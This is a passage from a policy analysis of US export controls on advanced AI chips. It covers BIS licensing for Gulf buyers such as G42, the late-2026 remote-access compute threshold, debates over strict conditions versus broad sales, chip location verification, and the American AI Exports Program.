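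A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS must tell the company the result within another five days. This is faster and more predictable than applying for an ordinary licence, but the test is broad. It covers US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance record. BIS expected the whole rule, which covers many goods besides chips, to spare exporters only about 50 licence applications a year, but a single approval can cover tens of thousands of chips.

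BIS describes the end date for G42 and Core42 differently in the rule's introduction and in the regulation itself. In the introduction, BIS writes that the companies must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The regulation has only a note, under which the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice, and the note does not mention the companies becoming American. Read literally, it means that becoming U.S. companies would not by itself keep the approval from expiring.

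The rule also does not define a "U.S. company". The phrase could refer to where G42 is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or who owns it. BIS uses "U.S.-headquartered" elsewhere in the rule, so the different wording may be deliberate or just loose drafting. The definition matters a great deal for G42, whose chairman is the Emirates' national security adviser, because the company could change its place of incorporation or headquarters far more easily than its owners.

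If the approval lapses, G42 keeps its installed chips, but sellers have to apply for a licence before each new shipment. The presumption of approval for the Emirates would still apply to those applications. G42's purchases would therefore become slower and less certain, but it would lose access only if officials refused or delayed its licences. If G42 did become a US-headquartered company, any data centres it had in Malaysia or Brazil would presumably qualify for the exclusion from the new licence requirement there.

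The list sets no limit on the number of chips. If G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year still applies, something other than the July rule must enforce it.

The imaginary operator would gain little from an approval like G42's. It could buy freely until the approval's end date, but it could not stock up on a chip that Nvidia had not yet made. By 2028 it would need a renewal or a licence. If it were a subsidiary of one of the eight American companies, it could place its whole order in 2028 without applying, as long as the list stayed the same.

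### New chips refused because of how old ones are used

Companies on the Emirati list must still follow BIS's end-use rules, which the November 2026 rule made much stricter. BIS's announcement (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting compute in third countries. It added that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's digest, takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

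The main new control is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, which applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Before shipping AI chips, the seller has to find out how much compute the data centre provides to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. These countries include Russia and Iran, but the main target is China. If the seller knows that the amount is or will be above 12,000,000 TPP, it needs a licence. BIS decides on applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions unless it provides otherwise.

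The table converts the threshold into chips. The figures for existing chips come from National Law Review, and the last row uses the assumed 2028 chip.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP | Share of a 20,000-chip fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 3.8% |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 1.7% |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 1.1% |
| Assumed 2028 chip | 100,000 | 121 | 0.6% |

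Because the threshold is fixed, an upgrade can push an operator over it even if its business does not change. Suppose the imaginary operator rents 500 H100s to a company in Shenzhen. They total 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. In 2028 the customer wants to replace them with 500 of the new chips, which would total 50 million TPP, about four times the threshold. The seller would then need a licence to supply the new chips to that data centre, wherever it was. The operator could avoid this by limiting its Chinese customers to 120 of the new chips in total.

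Operators have few ways around the count:

- Splitting the Chinese customers between several sites does not help if the sites share workloads over a network, because BIS adds "linked data centers" together.
- Renting through an intermediary does not help either. Compute for a Singaporean start-up counts if the start-up is training AI models for a Chinese company.
- American ownership, which removes the licence requirement in the five newly listed countries, is no defence here. WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres that US companies run abroad.

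The one exclusion is for data centres that provide these companies with compute only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. It does not cover systems that generate text or images, and the seller has to report the arrangement to BIS.

Sellers have to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A cautious seller will therefore hold back the chips, and BIS may never hear about the order. A compliance department at Nvidia or a server maker may make the first decision about the imaginary operator's 2028 upgrade.

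An operator in an allied country can still buy American chips, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses, but it must keep its Chinese business below the threshold or wait for its supplier to get a licence. Its Chinese customers, however, may be able to rent the same compute in the United States. National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover chips in an American data centre because they have never been exported.

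#### When the use changes after delivery

The control also applies to chips that an operator already has. Suppose the imaginary operator has no Chinese customers when it receives its new chips in 2028, but a year later signs one that needs 1,000 of them. BIS treats the change to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", so the operator needs authorisation before it starts the service. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that has the chips played no part in the original purchase. When sellers ship chips without a licence, they must warn their customers about this rule.

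This gives BIS some control over chips that are already installed, which licensing new orders alone does not. The operator can keep the chips and use them for other customers, but it cannot freely choose whom to serve.

#### The 90-day deadline

A separate provision, section 744.24(b)(3), covers operators that were already serving Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. To keep providing "significant" compute to such companies, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", in the wording that Morrison Foerster quotes. The rule does not define "significant" here, but A&O Shearman and WilmerHale both expect it to mean the same 12,000,000 TPP.

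WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that these licences would lift. This may be because an operator that has always served Chinese customers has not changed how it uses the chips, so it has made no "transfer" for BIS to license. BIS can still threaten to restrict the operator's future chip purchases. An operator that ignores the deadline might keep using its 20,000 H100s as before, but find in 2028 that nobody may sell it replacements. BIS has not said how long such restrictions would last or whether an operator could end them by dropping its Chinese customers.

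BIS could carry out the threat in several ways. The November rule lets it notify companies individually that they need a licence to ship specified items to a particular person or destination. It could block one operator by writing to a few suppliers, without requiring licences for the whole country. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that foreigners involved in evasion could also face temporary export bans or a place on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that exporters may supply only under special licensing rules. The Commerce Department will consider measures against countries that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on their exports to the United States, so an operator's choice of customers could affect companies that have nothing to do with AI.

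#### How firm the legal basis is

Lawyers doubt parts of this. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services but that Congress has not passed. BIS presumably had some doubt that it already had this authority when it supported the bill.

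BIS now also reads an older rule more broadly. Since 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export AI chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that, in BIS's view, the rule has always covered chips in a foreign data centre where such a company is the exclusive or main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. National Law Review calls this retroactive, and Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about earlier data-centre projects contestable.

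In late 2026, if BIS's reading stands, the imaginary operator can keep renting up to 757 of its 20,000 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. If it rents them 758 or more, it probably has to obtain a licence by the February deadline to continue. If a single Chinese company uses more than 10,000, BIS may regard the original sale as a violation, provided the sale took place without a licence after the 2023 rule came into force.

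The legal objections weaken BIS's control over installed chips more than its control over new ones. A court might well find that renting out compute in Malaysia is not an export, but shipping a new chip there clearly is, and the 2018 Act authorises BIS to control it. Even if BIS lost the argument about cloud services, it could probably still consider an operator's customers when deciding whether to license the operator's next order. The rule may also change before then, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on the threshold.

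### Repairs, spare parts and software updates

An operator that cannot upgrade will want to keep its old chips running for longer, so refusing it new ones creates less pressure if it can still repair the old ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance of May 2026 lets bona fide operators continue using and "servicing" installed chips for the time being, but it does not expressly allow suppliers to ship new parts.

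Parts are harder to obtain because a replacement AI chip is itself a controlled item. If 2 per cent of the imaginary operator's H100s failed each year, it would need 400 replacements annually. Each would be subject to the same export rules as a chip bought for expansion, unless it qualified for the licence exception for replacement parts, which the Bureau of Industry and Security restricts. Most exceptions are unavailable in the five countries added in November 2026, although National Law Review reports that several remain in some circumstances.

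For data centres above the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, section 744.24 offers no exception unless BIS creates one. A supplier that knew about the Chinese customers would apparently need a licence to send even a single replacement chip. Without one, the operator could still repair a power supply or a cooling pump, which are not AI chips, but its fleet would shrink as processors failed. Losing access would therefore be more serious than missing an upgrade, though the failures would take years to have much effect on a fleet of 20,000.

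US control over software updates is less clear. The rules also cover certain software and technology associated with the chips, but whether a supplier needs permission for a particular update depends on how the regulations classify it. Most AI chips keep working without an update, though they may run new AI models less efficiently or retain security flaws. The anti-clustering software in the withdrawn March 2026 draft would have gone further by limiting what a buyer could do with chips it already had.

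## The case for strict conditions

Because BIS decides on later chips as well as the first ones, it could demand a great deal before approving a sale. Several analysts and members of Congress argue that it should. They say a government that receives advanced chips in bulk gains power it may later use against American interests, so Washington should settle the terms before the chips ship.

Dent and Rumley (2024), in *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, a paper for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, compared four policies towards the Gulf: no controls, licences that BIS normally grants, licences that BIS normally refuses unless the buyer meets set safeguards, and a ban. They preferred the third, a presumption of refusal. Under a presumption of approval, they argued, a buyer may make pledges when it applies, but the process doesn't ensure that anyone checks them later. They expected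 a ban to protect the technology best but to push Gulf buyers towards China. BIS now presumes approval for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, so current policy is looser than the one they recommended.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China over three months. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US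 House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Controls on one country tend to move chip smuggling to another. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) noted that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after BIS put controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023. It predicted that controls on Southeast Asia would move smuggling again, perhaps to India or Latin America. Eighteen months later, BIS added four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil to its licensing list. This gives some support for setting conditions across a broad group of countries at once, although the choice of Brazil shows only that officials feared diversion there.

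Chinese companies can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. In November 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained advanced models on restricted Nvidia chips. She blamed the Commerce Department for leaving overseas data-centre loopholes open, according to Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*.

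Supporters of strict conditions disagree about how much of this renting to stop. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, would bar Chinese customers from using exported chips to train advanced models or for military and intelligence work. They would allow other cloud services, because they think the United States benefits from keeping Chinese customers dependent on foreign providers. Under the November 2026 rule, by contrast, the Chinese customer's purpose hardly matters above the threshold.

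### Models stored abroad

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. An American company that serves customers from a data centre in Abu Dhabi normally has to keep the weights there.

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) explains why some security analysts consider hosting AI data centres abroad dangerous. A host government has physical access to the building, which makes it easier to steal model weights. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information, and similar operations would be simpler on home soil. Gulf states also have weaker programmes against insider threats than America's closest allies do, so Chinese spies might reach the weights more easily there. A government that expected a major breakthrough could even seize the data centre, as Egypt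 seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

A host country seems unlikely to seize the hardware while it still needs American chips and engineers. Theft of model weights is harder to deter, because the host could copy them and deny it. If Washington found out, it could refuse to sell more chips, but it could not get the weights back.

### Where the industry settles

Even without theft or smuggling, large clusters abroad would give their hosts influence over AI. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that a country can tax and regulate the data centres on its soil and control who uses them. They compare hosts to the oil exporters in OPEC and argue that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm by taking it offline. They worry most about authoritarian hosts, which could use AI for surveillance and are more likely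 to hide accidents. Winter-Levy adds that having more countries in the AI race leaves each with less time for safety testing.

The economic part of their case rests on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. A year's delay costs a US site about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Projects take about 22 months in the Emirates and 24 in the United States, not counting any effect of the war with Iran. This two-month lead is worth only around 1 per cent of a site's value, which is unlikely to make developers leave the United States in large numbers. But if American projects took another year, the United States would fall from first in the ranking to fifth, behind the Emirates.

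In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk. They suggested that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would be too many, because Saudi or Emirati companies would then be on track to build data centres on the scale of the leading American ones. They counted a GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as 2.5 H100s. At that ratio, the 35,000 newer GB300s that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025 come to at least 87,500 H100-equivalents, well below the threshold. G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year would exceed it within two years. The threshold should probably be higher now, since the leading clusters have kept growing.

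Senate Democrats complained in 2025 that the deals to sell scarce AI chips to the Gulf states would deprive American developers of them, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. CEPA also warned that American companies could come to depend on Gulf energy to train their models, which would give the Gulf states leverage over the United States.

### What chips could buy

Winter-Levy distinguishes people who want to keep the most powerful AI within a few allied countries from people who would sell access in exchange for concessions. The two groups often support the same conditions but disagree about whether to sell at all. A host government's promise to drop Huawei does little to reassure someone who expects that government to steal model weights, and getting the promise requires a willingness to ship the chips.

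The bargaining argument for strict conditions is that Gulf governments badly want AI chips, which for now only the United States can supply in quantity. Lawfare recommends limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI, partly because the sums are large. In 2024 the venture arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI start-up Zhipu. American investors face limits on such deals, so Gulf funds can replace them while Gulf countries receive American chips. Lawfare also recommends that Gulf states pay for American cloud companies to expand in poorer countries, as Microsoft and G42 planned to do in Kenya.

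Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would prioritize restrictions on investment in China. They list other possible demands, including an end to joint military exercises with China, support for American positions at the United Nations and lower tariffs. They advised Washington to bargain hard immediately, because its leverage was probably greater then than it would be for years to come.

Critics in Congress argue that the Trump administration gave up this leverage when BIS moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5 in July 2026. Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks wrote in a letter that the Commerce Department had given no evidence that the Emirates had fully ended its AI cooperation with China (Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in another letter that the Emirates is the only A:5 country that belongs to none of the multilateral regimes through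 which governments coordinate export controls (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also cited press reports that Commerce staff had warned against the change.

BIS said it was rewarding military help and investment. The three Democrats were mainly concerned with keeping chips and models away from China, and neither military help nor investment does much to achieve that.

### The proposed conditions and their gaps

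Each of the conditions below deals with some of these dangers and leaves others alone.

| Condition | Proposed by | Risk it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut Chinese ownership ties and remove Chinese equipment | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Spying or diversion through partners and hardware | The same owners may keep Chinese holdings in another company |
| Limit investment in Chinese AI and chip companies | Lawfare | Gulf money speeding up Chinese AI | Smuggling, remote use and theft |
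| Replace Chinese cloud services used by government | Lawfare | Dependence on Chinese suppliers | Chinese companies renting American chips in the country |
| Screen Chinese investment in sensitive sectors | Dent and Rumley | Chinese influence over local technology companies | The host's own investment in China |
| Report where chips are and ask before moving them | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Smuggling | Remote use |
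| Meet US security standards where advanced models run | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Theft of model weights by outsiders | Seizure by the host government |
| Limit total chips and divide them among several companies | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | A leading AI cluster under one foreign owner | A government pooling the companies' chips |

Inspections would make several of these conditions more believable. Dent and Rumley recount that before G42 received its first H100s in 2024, the Emirates hired US government contractors to inspect the data centres' defences, installed military-grade encryption and barred Chinese nationals from the buildings. Dent and Rumley expected other countries with close ties to China to face similar demands. Inspectors can count servers and test locks, but they need to see customer records to find out who is using the chips remotely.

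Inspections also need to be backed by some penalty. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat to refuse future licences Washington's strongest tool, because chips need replacing after three to five years. Dent and Rumley similarly expected replacement and maintenance to give the United States a "continuous channel of influence".

The threat is more immediate if BIS releases a large order in stages. A buyer that has received all 100,000 of its chips can turn inspectors away and keep computing for years. If BIS releases 25,000 at a time, a buyer that fails the first inspection could lose three-quarters of its order. Staged releases do less to prevent the theft of model weights, since a host needs to copy them only once, and they also delay honest buyers.

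### Lighter controls for chips with security features

Most of these conditions depend on promises from governments and companies. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposed building some of the security into the chip and rewarding manufacturers that did so.

Burga proposed lowering the AI Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance from about 1,700 H100s a year for each company to 200 in places with a higher risk of diversion, such as Malaysia, Singapore and India. A buyer there could still get 1,700 if the chips carried a "High Security" certificate from BIS. The chipmaker would apply once for each model and have to prove that its security features worked and resisted tampering. BIS could withdraw the certificate if someone found a way to bypass them.

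The lower limit alone would not stop a determined smuggler. To collect 17,000 ordinary chips, they would need 85 shell companies instead of ten. Burga says setting one up can cost as little as a few thousand dollars. The extra cost is trivial compared with the chips' value of about $425 million, though 85 buyers are harder to pass off as genuine than ten.

Location checking is the feature closest to use. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic signature that identifies it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because that round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds.

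Delaying the signal only makes a chip look further away. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and respond from a machine near the server, which Burga considers very difficult to do for thousands of chips. Disconnecting a chip is easy, but the missing response would alert BIS. The check would not detect remote use, because a chip in Malaysia gives the same response whether its customer is in Penang or Shenzhen.

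Burga suggested other features for that problem. A chip could record its use without revealing the customer's data, or it could require a licence key that the supplier renews periodically, and slow down if the key expires. Renewable keys would give the United States far more power over installed chips than it has now. They would also take longer to develop, and a recipient might well see them as a foreign-controlled off switch.

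BIS has used this kind of incentive before. In 2016 it exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the owner encrypted it to a strict standard, and the large American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard. BIS has since rescinded the exception that Burga wanted to amend, but it could apply the same idea to the countries where it now requires licences.

Congress is closer to requiring such features than to rewarding them. The Chip Security Act has sponsors from both parties, and an August 2025 text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would make the Commerce Department require location checks before exporters could ship advanced chips abroad. The bill as introduced in the US Congress includes a finding that security features may allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partners. Unlike Burga's certificate, that finding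 does not entitle a buyer to anything.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put the Act into the annual defence bill. The same week, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can track where chips are. An industry group that Nvidia belongs to had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

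### Whether security is a pretext

Saif Khan suspects that the March 2026 draft required licences worldwide so that the US could bargain with allies. His suspicion is awkward for supporters of strict conditions, because he shares their worry about diversion. The draft gives some grounds for it. The Indian Express reported that the draft did not cover exports of model weights, which the AI Diffusion Rule had restricted. A government concerned mainly with security would have had good reason to include them, especially in a rule for the largest data centres.

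Supporters can reply that the problem is applying conditions to everyone. In May 2025, ten months before Reuters reported on the draft, the Carnegie Endowment argued against using blanket licences to extract trade concessions. It expected BIS to get stuck in dozens of negotiations and thousands of licence decisions, and either block exports by accident or trade valuable technology for very little. It wanted few or no controls on close allies, and proposed counting the whole European Union, Israel and Switzerland among them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy likewise warned against exchanging chips for "illusory investment commitments".

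This answers Khan for allies, but less well for other countries. The Carnegie Endowment thought Washington could ask India to lower trade barriers and switch from Russian to American oil and gas in return for chips. Those demands have nothing to do with keeping chips safe, though they are not a pretext if American officials make them openly. A narrower position avoids this problem. According to Winter-Levy, Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would use access to chips only to secure AI safety and security measures, such as incident reporting and protection for model weights. They would give up most of what the bargaining camp hopes to gain.

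Members of Congress suspect that private interests may also affect the terms. In two letters, Warren, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks cite Wall Street Journal reporting on Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, and World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks say the sheikh bought 49 per cent of the company days before the January 2025 inauguration. Neither letter shows that the purchase influenced the July 2026 rule, for which BIS gave other reasons. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks asked the Commerce Department for the text of any export control agreements with the Emirates.

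In 2024, Dent and Rumley recommended that Washington publish its security standards for chip exports and consult congressional committees before large deals, much as it does before major arms sales. Foreign buyers could then check US demands against the published standards, and would have less reason to fear that Congress would reopen a deal after they had signed it.

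## The case for selling widely on few conditions

Officials in the Trump administration, Nvidia and some Gulf specialists expect the United States to gain more influence by selling AI chips than by rationing them. David Sacks, President Trump's AI "czar" in 2025, complained that Washington "wants to control things" and said that "we've got to let the private sector cook", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025). Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spent much of 2025 lobbying officials to open up exports.

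### Customers who stay

The main argument is that early sales lead to later ones. A country that builds its AI on American chips, cloud services and models will probably go back to the same suppliers when it expands, and its engineers will work to American standards. Chavez's study for CSET quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, as saying, "We want the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack." A "stack" is all the layers of an AI system, from chips to applications. William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, said that continued US leadership depends on exporting AI to allies, according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

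The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts the new policy with the Cold War, when the United States tried to stop nuclear technology from spreading. The new policy spreads American technology to keep Chinese technology out. It might also hold Chinese companies back, because a chipmaker with few foreign customers has less money for its next design and attracts fewer programmers.

On this view, refusing a sale risks pushing the buyer towards Chinese suppliers, even if it keeps some chips away from China. Leading AI developers and cloud companies objected that the AI Diffusion Rule would do this to the roughly 150 countries in its middle tier. Dent and Rumley, who favour strict conditions, rejected a complete ban for much the same reason. The argument's strength depends partly on how many chips Huawei can make for export. But buyers can also use Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba, which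 are expanding in Malaysia and the Philippines, without importing any chips.

### Foreign money, foreign electricity

American developers also need money and electricity. In 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations said slow permits and a shortage of grid capacity were severely limiting new US data centres, while the Gulf had capital, energy and accommodating regulations. AI companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year in the United States, and critics of the Diffusion Rule saw the Gulf as the best source of more capital. In November 2025 the Saudi crown prince raised the kingdom's planned US investments from $600 billion to $1 trillion.

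Soliman of the Middle East Institute describes US-China competition as a "compute marathon" that the side with the most compute will win. Soliman therefore argues that the United States should add capacity overseas as well as at home, and that Gulf data centres could serve customers in Asia and Africa. On this view, a chip in Abu Dhabi is part of the American total, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry that the host government could tax, regulate or switch off that chip.

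Much depends on who operates the chips. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. According to its official summary, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 200,000 are for data centres operated by US companies and up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The American share is two-thirds, compared with four-fifths in the quota Reuters reported for the Emirates.

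War has weakened the case for running data centres on Gulf electricity. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates, and in July 2026 Just Security reported that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. It assumed a six-month construction delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5 per cent of capital spending. On those assumptions, a data centre in the Emirates would probably earn less than one in the United States. The war has done less to weaken the argument about Gulf capital, because Gulf investors can put their money into American sites.

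### What delay costs

Soliman calls the uncertain wait between US approval and delivery of the chips "regulatory fog". A long wait reduces the return on an AI chip, because the chip stays near the top of the market only until the next generation appears. Soliman wants a standard timeline, so that chips arrive when the data center is ready for them.

The Gulf deals give him some evidence. The first large approvals came six months after the deals' announcement, and by July 2026 only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42, according to Just Security. *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), from the law-firm digest Mondaq, also mentions reports of licensing backlogs and a staff exodus at the Commerce Department.

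Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt US data centre and estimated that a year's delay would lose it $550 million. The 35,000 chips approved for each company would fill a site of that size. If a Gulf site loses money at the same rate, the six-month delay from May to November 2025 cost up to $275 million per site, or a little under 3 per cent of its lifetime value. The true figure is probably lower, because this rough estimate assumes that the buildings were ready in May.

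The $275 million loss is substantial, but it does not show that licensing costs more than the losses it prevents, because Soliman does not estimate the cost of a diverted shipment or a stolen AI model. His remedy, published requirements and predictable timing, is also compatible with strict conditions.

### A menu of American packages

The administration turned these arguments into an export programme with Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order's stated aim is worldwide adoption of American AI technologies, standards and governance models (White House, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025). The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration asked for public comment that October and accepted proposals from April to June 2026.

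The first phase was for "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams of companies that can supply every layer of an AI system. An American "anchor member" leads each consortium. The table gives the main rules from the International Trade Administration's notice, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The notice's "countries of concern" include China.

| Layer | Examples | Main rule for suppliers |
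|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, networking, cloud services | At least 51% of the value should be US content |
| Data | Data pipelines, labelling systems | No companies from, or controlled by, a country of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | The model's owner must be at least 51% American |
| Security | Protection for models and systems | Same as for data |
| Applications | Software for hospitals, schools or banks | Same as for data |

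The hardware rule counts value from manufacturing in the United States, so servers built around chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan could fall short, though the department may still accept them. An American company can qualify by deploying and supporting a foreign model whose weights anyone can download, if the developer is not from a country of concern. In exceptional cases a foreign company can provide most of the hardware or the models, but only in packages for its home country.

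A package that the department designates goes on a "menu" that US officials present to foreign governments and companies. The consortium may get faster review of its export licence applications and priority referrals for federal financing, but designation does not guarantee a licence. If BIS is short of staff, faster review for these consortia could mean longer waits for other exporters.

The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November 2026 it named the first 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). The department's timetable implied decisions by about 19 September even for complete applications filed on the last day, so the list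 came eight weeks late. By then the department had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".

*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the packages, in which Salesforce offers AI agents that run on its own cloud architecture and use its own and other companies' models. A government that chose this package might not need to import any chips.

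Applications for a second phase, for "on-demand" consortia, were due to open on 30 November. These consortia form around a single deal and supply only the layers it needs.

The programme works alongside the licensing system, so a Malaysian company can choose one of the programme's packages and still have to wait while BIS decides whether to license the chips in it. *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that BIS issued its rule on remote access on the day the department named the 33 consortia.

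### What the buyer accepts

The call for proposals places its requirements on sellers. A consortium must disclose who owns its members, describe its security measures and exclude subcontractors and local partners from countries of concern. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs* likewise list no obligations for buyers. Neither document requires a buyer to remove its Huawei equipment or to invest in the United States.

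A buyer may still face obligations from other sources. The administration's AI Action Plan, as quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, told agencies to help with deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The department's web page on the consortia offers help to "trusted foreign buyers" but does not explain how a buyer qualifies. The consortium's security measures can become terms of the sales contract, and BIS can attach conditions to the export licence. A buyer therefore knows from the start that the package will largely exclude Chinese suppliers, but may learn the other terms only during negotiations.

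Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration must use the programme as economic statecraft. They warn against approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If Microsoft would have won a customer without help, official support for the sale gains the United States nothing. The selection criteria partly address this concern by favouring markets where US engagement could change a buyer's choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But the department can designate a package for any market.

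### Dependence as an unwritten condition

A buyer that hasn't promised to stay with American suppliers may still find it expensive to leave. Suppose a health ministry buys American chips, cloud services and AI models as a complete package. Its programmers write software for Nvidia chips, its records are stored in the American cloud, and its staff test their applications on the American models. Four years later, the chips need replacing. To switch to Huawei, the ministry would have to rewrite software, move its records, retrain staff and run two systems side by side for a while.

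Say the switch would cost $300 million. The ministry does better to agree to a concession that would cost it $100 million, such as dropping a Chinese equipment supplier, but to leave if Washington asks for one that would cost $400 million. The cost of switching therefore limits what Washington can demand. A buyer that expects a series of demands may also start preparing early to leave, for example by writing software that runs on several kinds of chip.

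A buyer's dependence on American chips has some advantages for Washington over a written clause, since it needs no inspectors and has no expiry date. But it does not specify exactly what the buyer must do, and it does not stop a customer from misusing the chips while continuing to buy them.

Dependence should also be stronger when a buyer takes more layers. A company that imports only chips can choose its own models and cloud software, while the ministry would have to replace almost everything. The programme's second phase could therefore increase sales but create less dependence per sale, because an on-demand deal may cover only one or two layers. Even a buyer that chooses a pre-set package may take only some of its layers.

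G42 has moved essential systems to Microsoft's cloud, which makes leaving harder. But it had earlier given up Huawei equipment under US pressure, so a rich company can change suppliers when the reward is large enough. MGX, the Emirati investment company, has also increased its backing for a Paris data centre built around the French AI company Mistral. Just Security takes this as a sign that Abu Dhabi wants options outside both the American and the Chinese systems. Chavez, who broadly supports the Gulf partnerships, warns that without governance and continuing US leverage they could end up technically American but "strategically unaligned".

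### Open sales, or investment as the price

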